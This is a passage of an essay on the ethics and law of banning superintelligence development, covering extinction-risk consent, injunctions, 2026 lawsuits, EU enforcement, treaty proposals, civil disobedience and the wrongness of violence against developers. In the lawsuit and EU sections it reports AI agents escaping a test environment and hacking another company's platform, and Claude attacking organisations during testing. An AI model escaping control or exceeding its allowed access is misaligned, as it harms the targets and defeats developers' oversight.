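The gap may not matter much for a launch with a 10% risk of extinction. Eight billion living people each have a claim against a 10% chance of death, and if those claims are enough to forbid the launch, nobody has to settle the moral standing of people who may never exist. The gap becomes important if living people want to take the risk. Suppose all of them, well informed and under no pressure, accepted a 10% risk in exchange for the 1,400 years of life in Bostrom's simplest model. On a simple rights theory, the launch would then wrong no one. The table shows which objections would remain.

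| Basis of the objection | Right or reason | After everyone alive has agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Living people's right not to be killed | Right | Gone, because they have waived it |
| Living people's stake in having successors | Adds weight to that right | Gone |
| Claims of possible people | Right, if such people can have claims | Remains |
| Sacrifices by people now dead | Right, if the dead can have claims | Remains |
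| Value of humanity | Reason only | Remains |
| Well-being of all future people | Reason only | Remains, and grows with their number |

A reason that belongs to nobody has one advantage over a right, because nobody can waive it. If Frick is correct, a unanimous vote would not settle whether to gamble with humanity's survival, just as the owners of the last manuscript of a great poem would still act badly if they all agreed to burn it. But he does not say how to weigh the value of humanity against centuries of extra life for billions of people. A 10% risk of losing humanity might be too high and a 0.1% risk acceptable, and his argument does not show where the limit lies. The longtermist calculation gives a definite answer, since a 10% risk means an expected loss of 10^15 lives, but it relies on adding up lives, which rights theorists have good reason to distrust.

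Universal agreement will not happen, if only because children cannot consent. The loss of future generations could still affect the verdict in less extreme cases. If the medical gains were as large as Bostrom assumes, a contractualist who considers only living people's prospects would have little reason to object to a large gamble, and a dying patient's complaint about delay might even favour haste. The value of humanity would give that contractualist a reason to wait without adding up small benefits to billions of people.

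The question also affects how people should prepare for a disaster. Suppose a government could build a remote shelter that would keep 10,000 people alive through a catastrophe that killed everyone else. If only killings count, the shelter is worth 10,000 lives, and the same money might save more people elsewhere. If the survivors could rebuild, Parfit and Frick would think it worth far more. A shelter might save humanity from a plague that someone engineered with AI's help, though it probably wouldn't help much against a superintelligence that was looking for survivors.

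## Whether the law may stop developers before any harm occurs

A government can build a shelter without restricting anyone, but to prevent the catastrophe it may have to stop developers from building a system that has not yet hurt anyone. The law already does this for some dangers. Drunk driving is a crime even if the driver gets home safely. For many other dangers, the person responsible has to pay compensation only after someone is harmed.

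### Forbidding a danger or charging for it

The American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways the law can protect what belongs to someone in an influential 1972 article. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants to take or destroy it must first get the owner's agreement, at whatever price she accepts. Under a *liability rule*, they may go ahead without asking as long as they pay her an amount that a court or official sets. A property rule protects a homeowner against a neighbour who wants her house, while a liability rule protects her against a government that wants to run a road through it.

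In 1970 New York's highest court applied a liability rule to a cement plant whose dust and vibrations were damaging nearby homes. The neighbours' losses came to $185,000, while the plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, so the court let it keep running if it paid the neighbours for their losses. One judge dissented because he thought this amounted to licensing a continuing wrong.

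One reason Calabresi and Melamed gave for liability rules is that if a plant needs the agreement of a thousand neighbours, any one of them can block a worthwhile project by holding out for an enormous price. Developers could make the same argument about superintelligence, since a property rule would give each of eight billion people a veto.

But a liability rule cannot protect anyone against extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or be paid. The prospect of paying for an accident gives a company a reason to spend money on avoiding it, but a company that killed everyone would pay nothing, so the rule would not make companies more careful about that risk either. Compulsory insurance would not solve this problem. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against five AI companies,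 Anthropic has told investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that when a company causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should make it pay extra damages for the larger risk it ran. Companies would then have a reason to be careful before a catastrophe that might leave no courts to punish them. But this depends on small accidents happening first, and a company can't pay more than it owns.

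To protect people against extinction, the law has to forbid dangerous development before it causes harm. It can do so without giving each person a veto. Drug regulators decide on the public's behalf whether a company may sell a medicine, and a similar agency could decide whether a developer may train a dangerous system.

### What the public would owe developers

Robert Nozick asked why a society should forbid any harmful act if whoever commits it pays full compensation. One of his answers was that if people could break each other's arms as long as they compensated the victims, everyone else would live in fear and get nothing for it. He also objected that someone who pays only enough to cover the victim's loss keeps all the gains from an exchange that the victim had no chance to negotiate. Likewise, an AI company that paid each person just enough to compensate for her risk would keep the rest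 of the profits from superintelligence.

Nozick therefore allowed people to forbid some risky acts, such as driving with epilepsy, if they compensated anyone the ban disadvantaged. The compensation had to let the driver live about as normally as other people, so he would get roughly the extra cost of taking taxis, but not necessarily the value of everything he lost.

On this reasoning, the public would owe little compensation to an engineer barred from building superintelligence, because she can still write other software and everyone else is barred too. Investors would have no claim to the profits they hoped for, since those would have come from the gamble that the law forbids. Companies have a better claim to compensation for data centres they built lawfully and can no longer use, although many of these could still run existing AI systems.

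Governments could afford even a generous settlement. Paying the companies $1 trillion would cost $125 for each person alive. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a one-in-80,000 chance of death is worth the same $125.

American courts are usually less generous than Nozick to people whose business is banned. When Kansas banned the making of alcohol, a brewer's buildings lost most of their value, and in 1887 the Supreme Court refused him compensation. Arizona's highest court did require payment in 1972, when it made a cattle feedlot move away from a new retirement town. It told the town's developer to cover the cost because he had chosen to build beside the feedlot. That reason doesn't apply to a ban on AI, because the public has done nothing comparable to expose itself to the risk.

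### What a court needs before it stops a danger

Judges can order someone to stop an activity before it does harm, but they want good evidence of danger before granting such an injunction. In the English case *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper manufacturer that needed clean river water sued a chemical company that was piling up waste upstream. The waste would start to leak a noxious liquid after some years. The judge required proof that the danger was imminent and that the damage would be very substantial. He dismissed the claim, partly because someone might discover how to make the liquid harmless before it began to flow. The manufacturer could sue again if the danger became imminent.

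An AI company could use the same defense, since researchers may learn to align superintelligence before anyone builds it. But the manufacturer risked only his business by waiting. If a superintelligence acted faster than a court could, the danger might become imminent only when it was too late to sue.

At least one American lawsuit has tried to stop a project that the plaintiffs feared might destroy the Earth. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole. The court dismissed the case. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, because a speculative fear of future harm does not count as an injury. It added that an order against the American government would achieve nothing, since the government did not control the accelerator.

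A suit against a frontier developer would face similar difficulties. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that a federal judge may grant a preliminary injunction only if irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. A 10% chance of extinction is not "likely" in the ordinary sense of the word, even though any safety regulator would consider it enormous.

Plaintiffs also need standing, which means a personal stake in the dispute. Federal courts generally require an injury that has happened, is certainly impending or at least has a substantial risk of happening. Finally, plaintiffs must show causation. If several companies are racing to build such AI, it is hard to prove that any one of them would cause the catastrophe, or that stopping that company would make anyone safer.

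### The lawsuits of 2026

ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports the most direct attempt so far. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models under California's unfair competition law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) says the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

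The nonprofits have a stronger case on probability than the men who feared the collider would create a black hole. Physicists had judged the collider safe, whereas the nonprofits' complaint quotes warnings from the defendants' own leaders, including Dario Amodei's 25% estimate. A company can hardly dismiss its own chief executive's warning. The nonprofits also cite harm that has already happened. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI did not notice for days.

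But proof of hacking more clearly supports an order against careless testing than one freezing all new models. The unfair competition law lets judges stop business practices that break other laws, but no American statute forbids building superintelligence. The nonprofits therefore also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a traditional legal category that covers activities endangering a whole community, such as storing explosives in a town.

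Federal rules on standing do not bind California's courts, but the state's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. This argument may succeed, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that a similar loss by a doctors' association was sufficient. Suing five companies together also makes causation easier to show, though it leaves out their Chinese competitors. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had reported in September that lawyers were sceptical of such suits.

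State attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf without showing that they lost anything themselves. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In November, Bot Mutiny relayed a Reuters report that this request was still pending. It also relayed an OpenAI spokesperson's statement that the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would resume only with more safeguards. The filing may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI's chief executive also endorsed a slower pace that month.

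Competition law can also discourage developers from slowing down. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a suit by AI users in Florida and California, who accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. Some of these companies are also being sued for building too fast. Congress could remove the antitrust risk by exempting genuine safety agreements from competition law.

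### A human-rights duty to regulate

The right to life may require governments to act before anyone sues a company. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the danger of extinction. Human rights treaties directly bind states, not companies, so the argument relies on a state's duty to protect people from threats that others create.

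The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to dangerous industrial sites. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities. The court held Turkey responsible for failing to protect the victims.

AI is a harder case because nobody knows whether the danger is real. When the police fail to protect a particular person from a killer, the court asks whether they knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. Uncertain future dangers would usually fail this test. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* favors the broader approach of the UN Human Rights Committee. The committee asks states to deal with reasonably foreseeable threats and holds that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. In a case about low-lying Australian islands, it considered dangers from rising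 seas 10 to 15 years ahead.

The article also invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying preventive measures when damage could be serious or irreversible. It concludes that states must assess the risks of AI and set up a licensing and supervision system.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the precautionary principle to a binding duty. Some lawyers think the principle permits states to act but does not require them to, and the article acknowledges that its meaning is unclear. A stricter reading would require developers to prove their systems safe, but the article says this reading lacks enough international support. Even if the argument succeeds, governments may choose their methods, so it supports regulation but does not establish that they must ban superintelligence.

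A climate change judgment from the European Court of Human Rights in April 2024 helps this argument in some respects. An association of older Swiss women, who are especially vulnerable to heatwaves, complained that Switzerland was doing too little to cut emissions, and the court agreed that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. Switzerland could not excuse itself by saying that other countries caused most of the warming. The court asked whether reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, and a British government that refused to regulate AI because other countries would build it anyway would face the same question. The court also let the association sue, but it rejected the claims of four individual members because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough.

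In other respects the judgment would be hard to extend to AI. The judges relied on a scientific consensus about warming and on targets that governments had already accepted, and neither exists for the risk of extinction from AI. They also left open whether Switzerland had violated the right to life. On the same day, the court rejected claims by six young Portuguese people against 32 countries besides their own, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. So a Londoner might be able to complain about Britain's failure to restrain Google DeepMind, but a Kenyan in Nairobi probably could not. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights to support a wider duty towards people abroad, but the United States does not accept that court's jurisdiction and is not a party to the European convention.

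### What European regulators can do now

The EU can act without proving that extinction is likely. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A 2025 code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of these risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

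Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission wants to know more about a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and about attacks by Anthropic's Claude on three organisations during testing. So far it has only requested information and is assessing the replies.

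The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the companies may still have failed to assess the risks properly, but Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the act applies to such failures. A superintelligent system could escape before its developer offered it to anyone, so if the exemption covers such testing, European regulators may be unable to act until the most dangerous stage is over.

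A company can also pay a fine and carry on, as the cement plant could. The Commission can go further and make a company restrict or withdraw a model, but only in the European market, so an American developer could keep training the same system in the United States.

### The 2025 statement and proposals for a treaty

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

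Of the two conditions, scientific consensus would address the danger, and public support would address the developers' power to decide for everyone. But the statement does not define consensus or name anyone to judge whether it exists. If a few sceptical scientists could block consensus, the ban might never end. If a panel chosen by governments decided, companies would have a strong incentive to influence it. Without building superintelligence, researchers would also have to show that it could be controlled, presumably by studying weaker systems and developing a theory that predicted how stronger ones would behave.

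Barnett and Scher want countries to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools they would need to jointly stop dangerous AI work. They treat the decision to use it as a separate step, though they hope countries will then halt frontier development, perhaps for decades. Someone who doubts that a halt is necessary can therefore still support building the off switch.

In November 2025 their institute published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 needed. Because companies train large models on many thousands of specialised chips, inspectors could enforce the limit by tracking the chips.

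People inside the industry have since asked for something similar to the off switch. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the companies' need for profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles, though none of these is an argument that a slowdown would be wrong.

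### Lost benefits and state power

The legal scholar John McGinnis argues against regulating AI for existential risk because AI's benefits are substantial and certain, while experts disagree about whether the danger exists. His argument is persuasive against a ban on AI in general but weaker against a ban on superintelligence. The benefits of superintelligence are also uncertain, and a ban on it would still let people use existing systems and develop specialised ones for medicine.

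Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. He thinks regulators should then allow a large margin of safety, but choose the cheapest measures that work. On that view, governments should prefer a licensing system to a ban if it would reduce the danger as much. Even if a ban would reduce the danger more, a long one would be a great loss to people who might have lived to benefit from superintelligence. Nozick's principle would not entitle them to compensation, because it covers people whom a ban forbids to act, not patients who miss a cure.

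Enforcing a worldwide ban would also give governments more power. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, acknowledge a risk that the world locks in something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship. They rate this risk as medium under a halt, the same as under today's light regulation, and as high if the American government races to dominate AI. Tracking chips in a few hundred large data centres would be much less intrusive than searching people's computers. But if better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems with fewer chips, inspectors would have to watch more and more people to enforce the same ban.

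Countries could also cheat on an AI treaty. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. An AI treaty might be easier to verify, at least while training still needs large data centres, because they use so much electricity that they are easier to find than germ laboratories.

### Which positions support a ban

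The objections affect some moral positions more than others. The table gives the legal measure that best fits each position, assuming a realistic danger of extinction.

| Position | Legal measure | When it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing benefits against deaths | Regulation, or a temporary ban if waiting saves lives overall | When more delay would cost more lives than it saved |
| Right against risk | Conditional ban | When the risk was low enough, or developers could justify it |
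| Fairness to each person | Conditional ban, with rules for sharing benefits | When the bargain was good for everyone and fair |
| Consent from every person | Ban | When everyone agreed, so probably never |
| Freedom from domination | Regulation or a conditional ban under public control | When the public chose to end it |
| Developers' liberties | Regulation, with bans only on acts that realistically threaten catastrophe | When the government could no longer justify it |
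| Building first to forestall worse actors | Ban that binds every serious developer | When building was safe, or if rivals escaped the ban |

Most of these positions allow for a temporary ban, as the 2025 statement does. A permanent ban follows only if everyone must consent, or if nobody will ever make superintelligence safe enough. Even someone who recognises a right only against actual harm can support a ban on reckless development.

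The positions divide more sharply over a ban that only one country adopts. Suppose a careful American company would reduce the total risk from 16% to 12% by leading the race, as in the invented example of a company that enters without speeding it up. If the United States banned the work and a more reckless foreign rival took the lead, everyone's risk would return to 16%. Consequentialists would then oppose the ban. A believer in side constraints could still support it by arguing that a government must not license its own companies to endanger people, even to prevent a greater danger from abroad. But the ban would be hard to justify to the people it was meant to protect, because it would make them less safe.

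## Whether people may resist or use force against developers

So far no government has banned the development of superintelligence, and people who fear for their lives may not want to wait for a ban. They could protest lawfully, break the law peacefully, or use force. Philosophers justify civil disobedience and defensive force in very different ways, so a good argument for a sit-in does not justify an attack.

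### Hunger strikes and blockades

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, about a hundred people protested outside its San Francisco offices against the race for more powerful models (AFP, *'We don’t want to die'*, 2026). Four days later, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike there. His demands include that Anthropic stop developing AI and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty (Davis, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*, 2026). The strike reached its tenth day on 2 December (Pho, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, 2026).

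Guido Reichstadter had gone without food for 30 days outside the same company in 2025. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that he stopped because his body was beginning to shut down. He had asked to meet Dario Amodei, who never responded.

A hunger striker risks only his own life, so he does not endanger others as he accuses the companies of doing. His fast is good evidence that he is sincere, but it is no evidence about AI. A company could hardly let whoever is willing to starve decide its policy, since a patient waiting for a cure could go on hunger strike to demand the opposite.

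Other protesters have broken the law. On 22 February 2025, Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent international ban, chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's offices, and members sat down in front of it. According to the SF District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS*, police offered to let them keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move. In August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before being removed (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

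### Pleading necessity

One of the blockaders, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. She believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest*. Her lawyer planned to plead necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a worse harm. In California, defendants must show that they acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative and did not create a greater danger than the one they averted. Kaufmyn's side also subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify about the risk, but the court quashed the subpoena.

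In 2026 the jury convicted her on all four charges, although Stuart Russell had testified as an expert witness for her defense. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business over free-speech problems. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, and she was to serve seven. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes her as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

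According to *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), a report by the Israeli news site ynet, the jury was not convinced that fear of AI justified breaking the law. The District Attorney's announcement does not mention the necessity defence, so it is unclear whether the judge let the jurors consider it, but the verdict sets no precedent in either case.

Protesters seldom succeed with a necessity defence. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected it for people who had splashed fake blood around an Arizona tax office to protest against American policy in El Salvador. The court ruled that people who break one law to protest against a different policy cannot claim necessity, because the crime itself does not stop the harm and they can always petition Congress. State courts need not follow that ruling, and juries elsewhere have been more sympathetic. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who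 had painted on a power station's chimney. They had argued, under a different defence, that they were protecting property from climate change.

The OpenAI blockade does not fit the legal test well, because chaining one door for part of a day could not have prevented extinction. But the protesters could still have been morally justified, since civil disobedience usually works by persuading people.

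### When peaceful law-breaking is justified

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. Protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice, so they act openly and accept the penalty. Rawls thought civil disobedience was normally justified if the injustice was clear and substantial, the protesters had already tried lawful appeals in good faith, and order would not break down if others with equally good complaints did the same.

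Kaufmyn acted openly and went to jail willingly. It is harder to say whether she opposed a *clear* injustice. Rawls wanted protesters to concentrate on denials of basic liberties, such as the right to vote, because other citizens can easily recognise them. Experts still disagree about whether AI could kill everyone. Protesters have a stronger case if they object that a few companies decide how much danger everybody else must bear, since some of those companies' leaders have publicly acknowledged the danger.

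The requirement to try lawful appeals first also counts against blockades. Polls show broad American support for regulation, several states have passed laws, and critics have lawsuits pending. Rawls allowed that some cases might be so extreme that people have no duty to try only legal means first. Someone who expects extinction within three years could invoke that exception, but the strength of their argument would depend on how reliable the forecast is.

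Joseph Raz argued in 1979 that citizens of a liberal state have no general *right* to civil disobedience, because they have a fair share in political decisions, though a good enough cause can still justify a particular act. His argument has less force for most of the people AI endangers, who have no vote in the countries where the leading companies are based. Candice Delmas goes further than Rawls in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) and defends some disobedience that is secret or deliberately offensive, but she expects resisters to respect others' interest in staying alive and unhurt.

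### Liability and lesser evils

At a press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, the AI researcher David Krueger said that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". Krueger called only for non-violent action, but people may normally use force against somebody holding a gun to their head. Whether they may use force against somebody who creates a risk depends on the theory of defensive harm.

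The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021, revised September 2026) distinguishes two main justifications for harming someone without consent. One is that the harm is a much lesser evil than the harm it prevents. If a bystander may divert a runaway trolley that would kill five people onto a track where it will kill one, this is the reason. The man on the side track has done nothing to lose his right to life, so the good achieved must greatly exceed the harm, and many people think his family would be owed compensation.

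By contrast, if a man tries to murder someone out of jealousy, his victim may kill him even though this saves only one life, and the man has no right to compensation or to fight back. He is *liable* to defensive harm, meaning that through his own conduct he has lost his right against the harm needed to stop him.

Liability alone does not make harming someone permissible. Three further conditions apply:

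- **Proportionality.** Nobody may kill an attacker to prevent a slap. The limit is much stricter for harm to bystanders, who are not liable, so a defender who throws a grenade at an attacker needs a far stronger reason if it will also injure a passer-by.
- **Necessity.** If breaking the attacker's arm would stop him as surely as killing him, the defender must not kill him.
- **Prospect of success.** Killing an attacker may be permissible if it has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has only a 10% chance. If breaking his arm has a 70% chance, killing him may be wrong.

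Philosophers disagree about whether an attacker is *liable* to unnecessary harm. Some think he keeps his right against it, while others think he has lost that right but the defender still acts wrongly by inflicting it. On either view, unnecessary harm is impermissible.

### The careful driver

Most people who create risks are very different from the jealous murderer. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines a driver who always takes care and keeps her car in good repair, but loses control of it through no fault of her own. A pedestrian in its path can survive only by blowing up the car with her inside.

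McMahan thinks the driver is liable. She knew that driving is risky and chose to do it anyway, and this drive will kill an innocent pedestrian unless he acts. McMahan compares her to a gambler whose bet has gone wrong. Either she or the pedestrian must die, and it is fairer that it be the person who took the gamble. This is the *responsibility account*, on which people can be liable without being to blame.

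The main rival accounts disagree about her. They also disagree about a homeowner who takes aim at a harmless stranger because the stranger looks exactly like an escaped murderer, and about a woman who has been blown down a well and will crush a man trapped at the bottom.

| Account | A person is liable if she | Careful driver | Mistaken homeowner | Falling woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability (Kimberly Ferzan) | is to blame for an unjust threat | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
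| Responsibility (McMahan) | is morally responsible for an unjust threat | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Moral status (Jonathan Quong) | responsibly threatens someone while wrongly treating that person as lacking a right | Not liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Causal (Judith Jarvis Thomson) | will otherwise violate someone's right, even blamelessly | Liable | Liable | Liable |

Critics think responsibility in McMahan's sense is too slight to justify killing someone. The pedestrian also knew that roads are dangerous, so perhaps a coin toss should decide whether the driver or the pedestrian survives. McMahan excuses a man who makes a phone call without knowing that a terrorist has wired his phone to a bomb, because the caller had no reason to suspect any danger. But the caller's risk differs from the driver's only in degree, and it seems odd that a small difference in probability should decide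 who may be killed.

Quong exempts the driver for another reason. He thinks careful driving benefits everyone enough to be a justified practice, so people have no right that others refrain from it. The driver therefore does not treat the pedestrian as lacking a right that the pedestrian actually has. Helen Frowe disputes this step in *Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm* (2021), and is among those who think it fair for people to bear the burdens of the risks they choose to impose. It does seem that a society can permit driving without any pedestrian giving up the right not to be run over.

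Even for McMahan, though, imposing a risk is not enough for liability. The driver becomes liable only when her car is about to kill someone, so the riskiness of driving would not have justified shooting her as she left home. Nobody yet knows whether any existing AI project will lead to catastrophe or, like most drives, harm no one.

A bystander may use force to stop someone from playing Russian roulette, even if the chamber turns out to be empty. This seems to be a counterexample, but the player is about to endanger a particular person for fun, and stopping him ends the danger. Someone who works on AI is usually trying to do something useful, many steps before any possible catastrophe, and stopping that person would not end the danger.

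### Small parts, honest mistakes

Thousands of people contribute to AI, and most contribute very little. Some philosophers think a contribution can be too small to make the contributor liable to serious harm. They say this of most civilians who support an unjust war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an apparent counterexample, in which a murderer pays 110 helpers to each pour a litre of water into a bath where he is drowning his victim. A hundred litres are enough to drown the victim, so no single helper makes a difference, yet it seems the victim could permissibly kill one of them if that were the only way to escape.

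The same case suggests that being replaceable does not remove liability, and replaceability is a doubtful excuse for builders anyway. In another case, a lookout falls asleep during a bank robbery that would have gone ahead without him. Saba Bazargan argues that the lookout can still be liable for his gang's threat to kill a witness, because he joined their common plan.

These cases have little bearing on ordinary work in AI. The helpers know they are assisting a murder, and the lookout has joined an armed robbery, whereas a programmer who improves a chatbot shares with her colleagues the aim of making a working product. If any causal link to a dangerous technology were enough for liability, customers, electricity suppliers and people whose pension funds own shares in a chip company would also be liable, which is a good reason to doubt so broad an account.

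The accounts differ on contributions that are uncertain or made in good faith. Suppose a researcher joins a company because she reasonably but mistakenly believes that her work makes everyone safer. She is not liable on the culpability account, because she is not to blame. She could be liable on the responsibility account, but only if her work poses an unjust threat that she could have foreseen. On Quong's account, she is not liable if she recognises everyone's rights and wrongly believes that preventing a greater evil justifies infringing them. David Clark thinks this exempts too many people from liability.

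Liability also comes in degrees. A person who is not liable to injury may still have no grounds for complaint if a regulator cancels her project or a court makes her employer pay damages. The argument from fairness, that people should bear the consequences of their own gambles, supports such measures far better than it supports violence, because they spread the burden and a court can reverse them if it has made a mistake.

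### Whether fear of extinction implies violence

In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to a charge often made by opponents of AI regulation, that if AI really might kill everyone, people would be justified in using violence to stop it. Some concluded that the belief that AI might kill everyone must be false or too dangerous to express. Fears of violence had also arisen in December 2025, when a member of Stop AI disappeared after San Francisco police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI.

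Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, answers that what frightened people might do about a technology is no evidence of whether it is dangerous. He also denies that believing AI is dangerous leads logically to violence, because violence would not work. A halt to superintelligence protects people only if it applies everywhere, since an AI built in one country can kill people in another. If one company closed, others would buy the chips it had been using. If one researcher stopped work, someone else would make a different advance a few months later. Cutting AI research by 5% would slightly postpone the same outcome rather than save 5% of humanity. He argues that desperation does not make violence effective, and compares it to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer.

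He adds that a movement that uses violence loses the sympathy of the public and politicians. The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Those campaigns tried to topple governments, expel occupiers or win independence, so the figures may not apply to a campaign against an industry. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that violent groups that succeed tend to conceal their violence afterwards. But nobody has produced good evidence that attacks on individuals would slow AI.

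Yudkowsky openly supports lawful force, including military enforcement of a treaty as a last resort. He argues that people can predict and avoid lawful force because it comes from a few known sources with rules that anyone can learn, whereas nobody else can know a private attacker's rules. A person who obeys the law therefore doesn't need to fear lawful force. Yudkowsky hopes that Altman, like everyone else, has only the law to fear.

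Another reader pointed out that states can also be arbitrary, and that Parliament's war against Charles I drew its legitimacy from rules the king had broken. Yudkowsky concedes that predictable laws can be very unjust, so predictability is not enough to make force legitimate. The force must also come from an institution that has the authority to use it and is accountable to the people subject to it.

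The argument from futility is limited too, because by Yudkowsky's own account less research would mean a little more time, and some people would value even that. His conclusion could also change if a single project became irreplaceable. Some philosophers think a doomed victim may fight back even when it is futile, to defend his honour or to protest against the wrong. Their usual example is a man surrounded by killers with no hope of help. People who fear AI, by contrast, are not certain to die, and they have other ways to resist and to protest.

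### Why private violence would be wrong even if it slowed AI

Private violence against AI developers is not justified defence, because it would fail the conditions of necessity and proportionality even if it delayed AI development for a while.

The evidence is too contested to support using force against developers. Informed estimates of the risk of extinction range from almost nothing to well over 10%, and nobody can say which project, if any, would cause the catastrophe. A regulator can reasonably act on such evidence because its measures are limited and people can appeal against them. An attacker who is wrong becomes the aggressor, like a homeowner who takes aim at a harmless stranger. On McMahan's account, that attacker is the one who has gambled with an innocent person's life.

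Lawful alternatives are also available, and some are making progress. Critics have brought lawsuits, legislators have passed safety laws, and the largest companies have endorsed a slower pace. These alternatives can make violence unnecessary even if they are not certain to work. Some philosophers think a defender must also consider other ways of achieving an equally good result. On this view, a person who could do as much for public safety by campaigning cannot call violence necessary, even if campaigning would not stop the project that worries them.

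Attacks also endanger bystanders such as relatives, neighbours, cleaners and firefighters, none of whom is liable to be harmed. An attacker could justify harming them as a lesser evil only with good grounds for expecting a far greater benefit, and no such grounds exist. Attacks would also put the public at risk, because frightened companies might work in greater secrecy and governments might move the research into military programmes, where outsiders could not check whether it was safe.

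Finally, nobody has authorised private attackers to act for humanity. Critics of AI companies object that a handful of people are taking a grave decision on everyone's behalf without asking them. An attacker does the same, with even less accountability. If each person could use force on the strength of a private judgement, the most mistaken would act first. Suppose 1,000 people each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that violence is justified. The chance that at least one of them does so is

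1 − 0.99^1,000 ≈ 99.996%.

In 2016 Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this general problem the unilateralist's curse. They proposed that people who share a goal should be reluctant to act alone when others who share it disagree. Leaders of the movement against superintelligence have repeatedly asked their supporters not to be violent, so anyone who attacked a developer in the movement's name would be overruling the movement as well as the public.

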